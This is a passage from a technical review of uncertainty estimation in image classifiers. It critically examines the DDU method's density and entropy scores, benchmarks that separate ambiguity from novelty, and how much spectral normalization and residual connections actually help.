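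The size of the values also suggests a numerical cause. At 1%, each class has at most 119 directions with measured variance and at least 393 without. If a test digit's squared deviations in those 393 or more directions add up to 1, a log-density of $-2.7 \times 10^{14}$ implies a variance of about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ in each direction. That is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic and does not reflect how digits vary.

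Mukhoti and colleagues also ran the test on CIFAR-10, where the average log-density was −1,715 with 10% of the data, −1,290 with 20% and −325 with all of it. With 10%, each class has 500 images, so the covariances are singular here too, but the log-density isn't extreme. This may be because only 13 directions lack measured variance. With 20% or more, every class has enough images to avoid singular covariances, so they can't explain the rise of 965 between 20% and 100%. That rise is better evidence for the claim than anything in the Dirty-MNIST test.

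As further support, Mukhoti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST between the negative log-density and the ensemble's mutual information. Recalculating it from the table gives the same number, so it was calculated from only three pairs of averages. Three unrelated pairs drawn from Gaussian distributions would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. The three entropy averages correlate almost as strongly with mutual information (−0.80), although the two should be unrelated.

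A fairer test on Dirty-MNIST would use from 10% to 100% of the dataset, so that all the covariances could have full rank, with results reported separately for clear and ambiguous digits. As the dataset grows, each group's entropy should stay level while its density rises.

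## Do the scores stay separate on natural images?

Ambiguous digits from an autoencoder are an artificial test. The ambiguity of a photograph isn't known in advance, so researchers ask several people to label it and measure how much they disagree. If 40 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat and 10 call it a dog, the entropy of their answers is 0.50, and if all 50 agree, it is 0. A good ambiguity score should rank photographs in roughly the same order as this entropy.

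### What human disagreement measures

CIFAR-10H provides such labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, and ImageNet-ReaL provides them for ImageNet's validation images. Valdenegro-Toro treats the distribution of people's answers as the true value of aleatoric uncertainty, while *probly* calls it a reasonable proxy.

People can also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) note that the detail that determines a label may be visible but hard to find. Two similar dog breeds might confuse most people but not a breeder. A network with enough examples could learn the difference, so this part of the disagreement is not aleatoric. People may also disagree about an ImageNet photograph because it shows several objects, such as a computer on a desk, even though each is easy to recognize.

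Label entropy is noisy when there are few annotators. If one person in ten would call an image a dog and the rest would call it a cat, five annotators will all answer "cat" 59% of the time, which gives the image an entropy of 0. With 50 annotators, this happens only 0.5% of the time.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods, including DDU, with five random seeds each. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs with each method except DUQ, which was unstable at that scale. For CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 from scratch.

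Twelve of the methods give several sets of class probabilities for each image, so the entropy identity can split their uncertainty into expected entropy and mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. The two parts therefore rank the images in nearly the same order, and a system could hardly use them to treat ambiguous and novel images differently.

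Each part also did well at the task meant for the other. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic part was notably good at predicting human disagreement.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so an ambiguous image tends to have fewer training examples like it. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated human disagreement with the methods' epistemic scores and found correlations of at most 0.45. They conclude that correlations of 0.78 and above come from a fault in the decomposition, not from the dataset.

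de Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as evidence of failure at all. If ambiguity and novelty really do occur together, two accurate scores must be correlated. The figure of 0.45 seems to answer this objection, since it is well below 0.78, but it is not a safe upper limit. Noise in the human labels lowers every correlation with them, and almost all the methods' best scores reached only 0.37 to 0.46. An epistemic score at 0.45 thus follows human disagreement about as closely as the scores meant to predict it.

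This could be because ambiguity and novelty coincide on ImageNet more than 0.45 suggests, or because the epistemic scores mostly measure ambiguity. The correlations alone are consistent with both explanations, but the epistemic part detects corrupted images poorly, which favours the second.

### DDU's last place on ImageNet

DDU doesn't split one set of predictions in this way, so the correlations above don't apply to it, but its novelty score still did badly. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean ImageNet images with mildly corrupted ones, at the second of five levels of severity, and measured how well each method told them apart. DDU's density had an AUROC of 0.675, the lowest of all the methods, including the softmax of an ordinary network.

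Several features of the test put DDU at a disadvantage:

- ImageNet has too few images per class to avoid singular covariances, and the benchmark's description of DDU mentions no correction for this.
- Training started from pretrained weights, as in the *probly* benchmark, which limits what spectral normalization can do.
- The team chose the training settings by how well each method predicted its own mistakes, which is not the purpose of a density.
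- Methods that give several sets of probabilities could use the best of up to fourteen scores for each task. DDU had to use its density.

The same kind of score did best on Heidrich and colleagues' corrupted driving scenes, where each class had plenty of examples. Having too little data per class is therefore a plausible main cause, although the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect.

De Jong and colleagues raise a more general problem with corruption tests. Blur can also make a label harder to determine, so an entropy score may detect the corruption by correctly measuring the added ambiguity. A test that counts this as detecting novelty favours entropy over density.

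The ImageNet result also doesn't predict the CIFAR-10 result well. CIFAR-10 has enough images per class to avoid singular covariances. The Mahalanobis score again performed far better than the others, but the order of the other methods changed. Across all combinations of methods and scores, the rankings for detecting corruption on the two datasets had a correlation of only 0.37.

DDU was slow on ImageNet as well. One batch of images took 2.39 seconds, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary network and 0.48 for an ensemble of five. Based on the number of multiplications alone, DDU should take only about twice as long as an ordinary network. The extra time may come from moving a thousand large covariance matrices through memory, or from an inefficient implementation.

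### Pairing two separate scores

The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation with human disagreement, which Mucsányi and colleagues count as a strength, and it was the best at detecting mild corruption. They therefore paired it with the ordinary softmax as the ambiguity score. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.15, compared with 0.78 or more between the two parts of the entropy decompositions. They attribute this difference to the paired scores coming from different parts of the network's computation, while both parts of an entropy decomposition come from the same logits. They recommend combining separate scores in this way and note the similarity to DDU.

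A low correlation between the two scores is useful only if the novelty score also detects novelty, because a random number would be uncorrelated with the other score too. Here the Mahalanobis score had an advantage, because it was the only method trained on corrupted images. Mucsányi and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' full version and fitted its layer weights on a balanced mix of clean and corrupted images, with corruptions of the same severity as in the main test.

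The Mahalanobis score lost its advantage at higher severities. At the third level, it did worse than both deep ensembles and shallow ensembles, which are single networks with several output layers. At the fourth and fifth levels, it also did worse than the ordinary softmax, even though stronger corruption should be easier to detect.

The same training may explain why the score was so weakly related to human disagreement. Ambiguous photographs should be about equally common among the clean and the corrupted training images, so giving weight to ambiguity would not help to separate the two groups. DDU does not train its score to separate clean from corrupted images, and its density could still fall for images that lie between two classes, as in the earlier example with the means 8 apart.

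Mucsányi and colleagues don't report the correlation between DDU's density and human disagreement. They used the density only to detect corrupted images, and for the other tasks they used whichever score from DDU's softmax did best. The benchmark therefore supports pairing a feature-based score with a softmax score in general, but it doesn't test whether DDU's own two scores stay separate.

The *probly* library could fill this gap, since it contains both DDU and CIFAR-10H. So far, its benchmark uses human labels only to evaluate methods that output sets of labels or sets of probability distributions.

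The ideal correlation may also not be zero. If ambiguous photographs are rarer in the training data, a good novelty score should be somewhat higher for them. A better test would compare clear and ambiguous photographs that have equal numbers of similar training examples. Density should then be about the same for both groups.

### Changing one cause at a time

De Jong and colleagues avoided human labels by changing the training data. In their first experiment, they trained networks on 1% to 100% of a dataset, which should mainly affect epistemic uncertainty. In the second, they shuffled 0% to 100% of the training labels, which should mainly affect aleatoric uncertainty. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wine and recordings of brain signals.

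Each score should respond to its own cause and not to the other score's. Without the second condition, a measure of total uncertainty would pass as either score, because it rises in both experiments. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) had already found that learning one kind of uncertainty affects the estimate of the other.

De Jong and colleagues combine the conditions in one number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

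$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|r_{A,\text{noise}} - 1| + |r_{E,\text{size}} - 1| + |r_{A,\text{size}}| + |r_{E,\text{noise}}|\Big)$$

Here $r_{A,\text{noise}}$ is the correlation between the average aleatoric score and the error rate as the label noise changes. The other terms are defined the same way, with $E$ for the epistemic score and "size" for the amount of training data. A perfect pair of scores has an error of 0. If both scores rise in line with the error rate in both experiments, all four correlations are 1 and the error is 0.5.

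With the entropy decomposition, the errors on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.295 for MC dropout to 0.415 for a deep ensemble of ten networks. For an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, the error was 0.248, with these correlations:

| Size of correlation with error rate | As label noise changes | As dataset size changes |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric score | 0.999 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
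| Epistemic score | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.974 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic score behaves almost ideally, but the aleatoric score changes strongly with the amount of data. Each correlation comes from only four noise levels or four dataset sizes in a single run. With so few points, a score that rose and then fell could have a correlation near zero.

DDU was not among the methods, but the softmax entropy of its single network probably also changes with the amount of training data, because the aleatoric score is an average of softmax entropies from several networks. DDU ignores entropy when the density is low, which may remove some of the affected images if the density correctly identifies them.

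Studies also disagree on the direction of the change. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew, while Mucsányi and colleagues found that it fell for most methods. In the latter's deep ensemble, the average expected entropy fell from 0.235 with 10% of CIFAR-10 to 0.103 with half of it and 0.084 with all of it. One possible reason for the disagreement is that de Jong and colleagues, who also used a much smaller network, trained for more epochs on smaller datasets, which can make a network overconfident when it has little data.

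Pretraining also changes the result. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from ImageNet weights, the error rose from 0.332 to 0.545, which is worse than using total uncertainty for both scores. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained weights for ImageNet, which could have contributed to their high correlations. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because their CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights and had even higher correlations.

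These experiments compare averages over a whole test set. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average result doesn't guarantee separate scores for individual images, which DDU needs to classify an input as ambiguous or novel.

A recent label-noise test, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), also leaves out feature densities. It divides the percentage increase in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage increase in aleatoric uncertainty, and treats ratios above 0.3 as substantial contamination. This ratio would make little sense for DDU because a log-density has no natural zero. A fall from −100 to −110 is 10%, but if a change of units adds 90 to both values, the same fall becomes 100%.

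The units also complicate any test that retrains the network. If all 640 features of a Wide-ResNet became 4.5 times smaller, the log-density would rise by about 965, enough to account for the entire rise that Mukhoti and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 when they increased the training data from 20% to 100%. One could avoid this problem by measuring, within each network, how far the average log-density of test images falls below that of the training images, because a change in feature scale shifts both by the same amount. This gap should shrink with more training data.

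### Disagreement between medical annotators

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on QUBIQ, a medical segmentation challenge with seven tasks across four imaging datasets. In each task, several annotators mark the pixels that belong to a structure, and the goal is to predict what fraction of the annotators marked each pixel.

The evaluation applies a series of thresholds to the predicted and true fractions. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, it keeps only pixels with a fraction above 0.7. It then measures the overlap between the predicted region $P$ and the true region $T$ with the Dice score:

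$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

Averaged over thresholds, images and tasks, and then over five training runs, the results in percent were:

| Method | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.4 ± 1.3 |
| Energy score | 77.3 ± 1.5 |
| Ensemble of three networks, predictive entropy | 82.3 ± 0.8 |
| DDU | 82.6 ± 1.1 |

DDU and the ensemble predicted disagreement between annotators about equally well, and both beat the softmax. If DDU separates ambiguity from novelty as claimed, its *entropy* should predict this disagreement. But the comparison lists softmax and DDU separately, so the DDU result probably uses the density. If so, the novelty score predicted disagreement better than the ambiguity score did, which is evidence against the claimed separation. This could happen at the edge of a structure, where a pixel's features may lie between those of the two classes and therefore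 have low density.

The softmax may also have scored lower because of how Mukhoti and colleagues converted uncertainty into fractions. They rescaled each uncertainty to a value $u$ between 0 and 0.5, then predicted $1-u$ for pixels classified as part of the structure and $u$ for the others. Suppose 80% of annotators mark a pixel and the network correctly gives it a probability of 0.8. Its entropy is 0.50, out of a maximum of 0.69. If that maximum becomes 0.5 after rescaling, then $u = 0.36$ and the predicted fraction is 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, the evaluation would wrongly exclude this pixel, even though 80% of annotators marked it. The softmax probability itself would have been a fairer baseline.

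## How much does spectral normalization help?

The density score can flag a shoe only if the network gives it different features from the digits. DDU relies on spectral normalization and residual connections to keep those features apart. The usual argument for combining them is that together they bound how much a residual block can change the distance between two inputs.

### A bound on distances

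A residual block adds a correction $f(x)$ to its input, so its output is $x + f(x)$. Suppose the correction has Lipschitz constant $c$. This means that for any two inputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\| \le c\,\|a-b\|$$

The block's outputs for $a$ and $b$ differ by $(a-b)$ plus $(f(a)-f(b))$. The second part is at most $c$ times as long as the first. At worst it points in exactly the opposite direction and cancels part of the difference, or in the same direction and adds to it. Therefore

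$$(1-c)\,\|a-b\| \;\le\; \|a+f(a)-b-f(b)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|a-b\|$$

If $c$ is below 1, the lower bound is positive, so two different inputs can't produce the same output. A map with a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound is called bi-Lipschitz.

The bounds multiply from block to block. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has twelve residual blocks, and if all of them satisfied the inequality, a distance of 1 could end up anywhere in these ranges:

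| $c$ in each block | Smallest final distance | Largest final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-12}$ | 2,200 |

These are worst cases, in which every block shrinks or stretches the same difference by the maximum amount. Still, the guarantee is weak unless $c$ is small.

Spectral normalization is meant to control $c$. A layer's largest singular value is its Lipschitz constant, and ReLU, the usual activation function, never moves two values further apart. If the correction has two layers, each with a largest singular value of at most $s$, then $c$ is at most $s^2$. The bound therefore guarantees something only if $s$ is below 1.

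### Why the bound doesn't cover DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit to 3. With two layers per correction, $c$ can then be as large as 9, which makes the lower bound −8 times the original distance. Any network satisfies this bound, because distances are never negative.

Feature collapse is possible even when each layer's singular values are limited to 1. Suppose a feature $x_2$ is never negative. The first layer of the correction can pass it on, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the second layer can multiply it by −1. The block then outputs $x_2 - x_2 = 0$, which erases the feature. With a limit of 0.7 on each layer, the correction could cancel at most 49% of any difference in $x_2$.

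The limit also doesn't cover the batch normalization layers in residual networks, because Mukhoti and colleagues apply it only to the convolutions. Batch normalization divides each feature by its standard deviation over a batch of images, so a standard deviation of 0.2 stretches distances fivefold. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed several single-network methods and found that only one, a Gaussian process method called DUE, limits these layers too.

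In a standard ResNet-18 block, batch normalization comes directly after each convolution and cancels any rescaling of its weights. Halving the weights also halves the standard deviation of the output, which batch normalization divides by, so the result is the same as before. Spectral normalization therefore doesn't directly limit how much the block stretches its input, though it can still influence training because the size of the weights affects how much each update changes their direction. A Wide-ResNet puts batch normalization before each convolution, so the limit on the last convolution in a block still holds.

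A tighter limit would bring the theory closer to practice, but it would also make classification harder. Postels and colleagues chose the limit that gave the lowest classification loss on held-out data, which was 6 for MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10. Tuning DUQ's gradient penalty the same way gave a value of zero, which removed its protection against feature collapse. Classification loss is a poor guide for choosing these settings because a network can classify familiar images well while discarding the information that would reveal a novel one.

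### Estimating the largest singular value

The limit is also approximate, because training mostly estimates the largest singular value by power iteration. Starting from a vector $v$ of length 1, each step computes

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top W v}{\|W^\top W v\|}, \qquad \sigma(W) \approx \|Wv\|$$

If a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and another by 2, and $v$ starts halfway between these directions, the first three estimates are 3.16, 3.91 and 3.99.

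The estimate of a layer's largest singular value is never above the true value, so the rescaled layer can exceed its limit. For example, if the true value is 4, the estimate is 3.16, and the limit is 3, the program multiplies the weights by 0.95 and leaves a singular value of 3.8. The estimate usually approaches the true value during training, because the vector is kept from one update to the next and the weights change only slightly between updates.

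Mukhoti and colleagues use this approximation for 3×3 convolutions and an exact algorithm for 1×1 convolutions. With a limit of 3, the approximation error matters little for the theory, because the lower bound would be vacuous even if the layers met the limit exactly.

### No network can keep all images apart

A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels, and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 reduces them to 640 features. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 can be one-to-one, whatever its weights. The residual bound applies to blocks whose input and output have the same size, so it doesn't hold where the network reduces the number of dimensions.

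The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that a continuous map from the surface of a ball in $n+1$ dimensions to $n$ dimensions must give some pair of opposite points the same value. In the space spanned by any 641 independent directions in pixel space, the images at distance $r$ from a photograph of a dog form such a surface. Because the feature vector has 640 dimensions, two of these images, on opposite sides of the photograph and $2r$ apart, must have identical features.

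Any guarantee can therefore cover only a smaller set of images. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static. Photographs probably occupy a much thinner set, and a network could be one-to-one on that set. Jimenez and Katzfuss accordingly state the bi-Lipschitz condition in terms of distances between inputs that differ in meaning. But a novelty detector must also work on inputs unlike its training data, and nobody knows in advance which set of images those will come from.

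Spectral normalization controls ordinary distances between pixel values, which can have little to do with meaning. If a picture has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The two pictures look the same but are as far apart as two pictures can be. A wolf and a dog in the same pose against the same background can be much closer together. Postels and colleagues suspect this is why stronger regularization does not reliably improve uncertainty on images.

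### Why distances may survive anyway

Features won't necessarily collapse without a guarantee. Postels and colleagues point to an explanation in *Can Convolutional ResNets Approximately Preserve Input Distances?* (Smith and colleagues, 2021), which analyses images by spatial frequency. On this account, a network may preserve differences in the coarse structure of an image, such as its large light and dark areas, even if it loses fine detail.

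One of DDU's changes to the architecture shows how this can work. When a residual network halves the resolution of an image, it must also shrink the copy of the input that bypasses the correction. The usual shortcut is a 1×1 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, so it sees only the top-left pixel of every 2×2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues take the average of the patch instead:

| Patch (top row; bottom row) | Usual shortcut sees | Average |
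|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0; 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 1; 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1, 0; 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1; 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unlike the usual shortcut, averaging can distinguish the first two patches, one mostly dark and the other mostly bright, so it preserves the coarse structure better. It can't distinguish the last two, which differ only in their fine pattern, but the correction may still pick up some of that detail.

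Mukhoti and colleagues' other change is to replace the ReLU activation function with leaky ReLU. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so −1 and −5 become identical. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead, so −1 and −5 become −0.01 and −0.05, which are still different, though the difference is a hundred times smaller.

A small difference in features can be enough for a Gaussian density to separate novel inputs from training examples. If the features of digits have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, a shoe 0.02 away is 20 standard deviations from the mean. Shrinking every feature by the same factor adds the same constant to every log-density and leaves the ranking unchanged. DDU therefore needs the network to keep novel inputs far away relative to the spread of the training examples, not to preserve distances as such. The bi-Lipschitz condition doesn't directly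 measure this relative distance. Relative distance is no longer enough when the program adds a fixed constant to singular covariances, because differences much smaller than that constant then have little effect.

### Density with and without normalization

Since the theory doesn't settle whether normalization helps, the best evidence comes from training the same network with and without it. Mukhoti and colleagues did this with the Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaging over 25 runs. They measured both softmax entropy and density, which makes it possible to separate the benefit of using a density from the benefit of normalization:

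| AUROC | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, not normalized | 0.9444 | 0.8939 | 0.8842 | 0.7742 | 0.8153 |
| Entropy, normalized | 0.9405 | 0.9002 | 0.8907 | 0.8537 | 0.8257 |
| Density, not normalized | 0.9608 | 0.9094 | 0.9062 | 0.8754 | 0.7813 |
| Density, normalized | 0.9786 | 0.9134 | 0.9107 | 0.8753 | 0.8313 |

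For networks trained on CIFAR-10, most of the improvement on similar images comes from replacing entropy with density. Against CIFAR-100, this change raises the AUROC of an ordinary network by 0.0155, and spectral normalization adds only 0.0040. The split is similar for Tiny-ImageNet. For house numbers, normalization accounts for about half of the total gain of 0.034. All three gains from normalization are larger than the uncertainty reported for the averages, so they are probably real for this network.

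The results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 are less consistent. Normalization doesn't change how well the density detects house numbers, but it improves detection of Tiny-ImageNet images by 0.05. Without normalization, the density is worse than entropy at detecting those images.

The 0.05 gain may partly reflect how the team repaired the singular covariances on CIFAR-100, because the effect of a fixed repair constant depends on the scale of the features, which normalization could change. In a replication by Steger and colleagues, a normalized Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100 had almost the same accuracy as the original, but its density detected Tiny-ImageNet images with an AUROC of only 0.541, compared with 0.831 in the original. That difference is almost six times the gain from normalization, so something else in the implementation must matter more.

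Normalization also improved the entropy score. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the novel images, it raised entropy's AUROC from 0.774 to 0.854. The DDU paper's main comparison is between the density of a normalized network and the entropy of an ordinary one, and DDU leads by 0.101. When both scores come from the same normalized network, density leads entropy by only 0.022. Its lead over the energy score is 0.011.

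The five-network ensemble that DDU outperformed on this task reached 0.795, but its networks didn't use spectral normalization. The softmax entropy of a single normalized network also scores higher than that ensemble. DDU's advantage over the ensemble therefore doesn't show that density measures novelty better than disagreement among networks does. An ensemble of normalized networks would have been a fairer comparison.

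Liu and colleagues' SNGP experiments had already shown that spectral normalization can help a standard output layer detect novel images, so its benefit isn't limited to methods that measure distance or density.

Normalization doesn't guarantee good features either. Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted their Gaussians to the features of an SNGP network, which had residual connections and normalization but a different output layer during training. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this density had an AUROC of 0.900 against CIFAR-100 and 0.903 against Tiny-ImageNet. The ordinary softmax network without normalization did better on both, at 0.909 and 0.906.

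The same ablation weakens one of the paper's explanations for earlier failures. Mukhoti and colleagues note that a previous density method reached only 0.74 on house numbers, and suggest this was because its features were unconstrained and it used one estimator for both kinds of uncertainty. Their own network reached 0.961 without spectral normalization, so the lack of normalization can explain little of that gap.

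### Do residual connections matter more?

Mukhoti and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the small effect of normalization in the Wide-ResNet. They suggest that residual connections may be what makes novel inputs detectable, since the shortcut carries information about the input past each correction. They also cite VGG-16, which has no residual connections and whose feature density is worse at detecting novel inputs.

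Spectral normalization hardly affects VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This is expected if limiting how much a network stretches distances helps only when the network has such connections. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the density's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.896 on house numbers and slightly lowered it on the two datasets more similar to CIFAR-10. The changes were just as small for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

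But the comparison between VGG-16 and the Wide-ResNet doesn't isolate residual connections. The Wide-ResNet is also deeper, has more features and classifies CIFAR-10 more accurately, at 96.0% compared with 93.6%. Its softmax entropy is better too, and by a wider margin than its density. The AUROCs below are for networks without normalization, trained on CIFAR-10:

| Novel images | Density: VGG-16 | Density: Wide-ResNet | Entropy: VGG-16 | Entropy: Wide-ResNet |
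|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.893 | 0.961 | 0.858 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.894 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.906 | 0.831 | 0.884 |

Residual connections helped entropy more than density in all three tests, and density improves on entropy by about twice as much in VGG-16 as in the Wide-ResNet. If residual connections helped mainly by preventing feature collapse, density should have gained more. The simplest explanation is that the Wide-ResNet is a better network overall. When VGG-16 is trained on CIFAR-100, density does worse than entropy on both collections of novel images, but this may be due to singular covariances, which aren't limited to residual networks. VGG-16 has 512 features, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, too few for a nonsingular covariance for each class.

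A better test would remove only the residual connections from a network. Mukhoti and colleagues came close to this on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two crescents. They trained a four-layer network with 128 units per layer, residual connections and spectral normalization, and its feature density was high only near the data. The density of a similar network with neither residual connections nor spectral normalization did not follow the data well. This supports using the two together, but it doesn't show which one mattered, and the inputs had only two dimensions.

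### The missing network on Dirty-MNIST

The most striking evidence for DDU's training method comes from Dirty-MNIST, where density separated digits from clothing much better in a spectrally normalized ResNet-18 than in LeNet or VGG-16. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that density works only with suitable constraints on the features, but they did not train a ResNet-18 without normalization as a control.

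Jimenez and Katzfuss tested an ordinary ResNet-18 without spectral normalization, and its feature density scored 0.99, the same as the normalized network's. Rounding to two decimals could hide a small difference, and their plots do show slightly better separation with normalization. Even so, the ordinary ResNet-18 achieves most of the improvement over VGG-16.

Mukhoti and colleagues also use this dataset to argue that their network has no feature collapse. If a shoe had the same features as some digit, it would have the same density, so the densities of clothing and digits would overlap. They see no overlap in their plot. This is a sensible check, although an AUROC of 0.9991 implies a little overlap. Passing it with clothing doesn't show that the network would pass with other novel inputs, or that normalization prevented the collapse, since the ordinary ResNet-18 nearly passes too.

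VGG networks may also do better than the original comparison suggests. Steger and colleagues tested how well density separates only the ambiguous digits from clothing in networks without residual connections or normalization. Over five runs, average AUROC was 0.798 for LeNet, 0.978 for VGG-11 and 0.973 for VGG-16, compared with 0.999 for a ResNet-18. The test digits differ from those in the original comparison, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but VGG density clearly can separate digits from clothing most of the time.

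The same experiment suggests that architecture affects how well DDU separates ambiguity from novelty. Steger and colleagues report DDU's AUROC for distinguishing clear from ambiguous digits as 0.53 for ResNet-18, 0.53 for LeNet, 0.60 for VGG-11 and 0.73 for VGG-16. They don't label the score, but it is probably the density, because the softmax entropy of the same networks scores between 0.93 and 0.95. If so, ambiguity barely affects the density in ResNet-18, as DDU requires, but clearly affects it in VGG-16. LeNet also scores 0.53, but its density is the worst at detecting clothing, so a density that is barely affected by ambiguity can still be poor at detecting novelty.

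Spectral normalization changes how tightly the features cluster by class. Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and measured the share of feature variation within classes at every layer. In the ordinary network, this share fell below 0.2 well before the last layer, so images of the same class were already close together. With normalization, it stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. The normalized network's intermediate layers were also worse at classifying images by their nearest class mean, which suggests that the network spread classification over more of its layers.

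This supports the idea that normalization delays collapse. It may also explain why fitting the Gaussians to an earlier layer of an ordinary network can replace normalization, at least on a test as easy as Dirty-MNIST.

### Tighter and looser limits

If limiting the singular values is what improves detection, the value of the limit should matter. Steger and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without normalization, with a limit of 3 and with a limit of 7. The AUROC of the density, averaged over five runs, was:

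| Novel images | No normalization | Limit of 3 | Limit of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8896 | 0.8903 | 0.8896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.8923 | 0.8923 | 0.8923 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.9070 | 0.9066 | 0.9058 |
| Textures | 0.9562 | 0.9556 | 0.9568 |
| SVHN | 0.9361 | 0.9459 | 0.9481 |

Only the AUROC for detecting house numbers changed by more than about 0.001. It rose by 0.010 to 0.012, in the same direction as the larger gain in the original ablation. But the looser limit did at least as well as the tighter one, and differences of this size can arise by chance. For an ensemble of five networks on the same task, the AUROC was 0.941 without a limit, 0.950 with a limit of 3, and 0.940 with a limit of 7.

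The effect may be smaller here than in the Wide-ResNet because of the order of the layers. In a standard ResNet-18 block, batch normalization follows the convolutions and cancels their rescaling. Other differences between the two studies could also explain the smaller effect.

SNGP was more sensitive to spectral normalization than DDU. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.870 without normalization, 0.942 with a limit of 3 and 0.863 with a limit of 7. SNGP's output layer compares distances in feature space with a fixed length scale, so it can go wrong if training changes the size of the features. DDU fits its Gaussians after training, so they adapt to the features. Spectral normalization may therefore be more important for SNGP, from which DDU borrowed it, than for DDU.

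Postels and colleagues varied the limit over a wider range. They trained small networks on MNIST, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. For DDU, this measure had a Pearson correlation of −0.30 and a rank correlation of −0.43 with regularization strength.

The sign of the correlation is hard to interpret because Postels and colleagues don't specify whether they correlated the results with the limit or with the strength of regularization, which increases as the limit gets smaller. Tighter limits went with slightly better rankings if they used the limit, and slightly worse ones if they used the strength.

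The correlation is weak in either case. The search covered eleven limits, from 1 to 15. If each contributed one point, two unrelated quantities would show a Pearson correlation at least this large about 37% of the time. By comparison, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a method that regularizes features by training the network to reconstruct its input from them. This forces the features to retain information directly, without relying on distances between pixels.

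Postels and colleagues also tested novelty detection, which a ranking of mistakes doesn't measure, by plotting how well the same networks detected clothing and characters from other alphabets. Those results did not depend on the limit either. The main weakness of the sweep is the network, a plain stack of three hidden layers with 100 units each. They describe no residual connections, and without them, limiting how much a network stretches distances doesn't limit how much it shrinks them. The sweep therefore shows that normalization alone has little effect in a small network, but it is weaker evidence about DDU, which combines normalization with residual connections.

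### Smooth features and good features

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that combination on a small convolutional network. They trained a plain version, one with spectral normalization, and one with both spectral normalization and a residual connection, all on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. They then froze the features and fitted two novelty detectors to them.

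One was an ensemble of 32 output layers that share the same features and signal novelty by disagreeing. Its AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.676 in the plain network to 0.737 with normalization and a residual connection. The other, orthonormal certificates, finds directions in feature space along which the training images have values close to zero, and treats large values along them as a sign of novelty. Its AUROC fell from 0.305 to 0.202, so it ranked house numbers as even less novel than before.

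Neither detector is DDU's density, but the certificates resemble it because, like a Gaussian, they are most sensitive to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. However, the certificates depend on the overall length of the feature vector, so a novel image with small features can look familiar. A Gaussian centred on a class mean would not necessarily have this problem.

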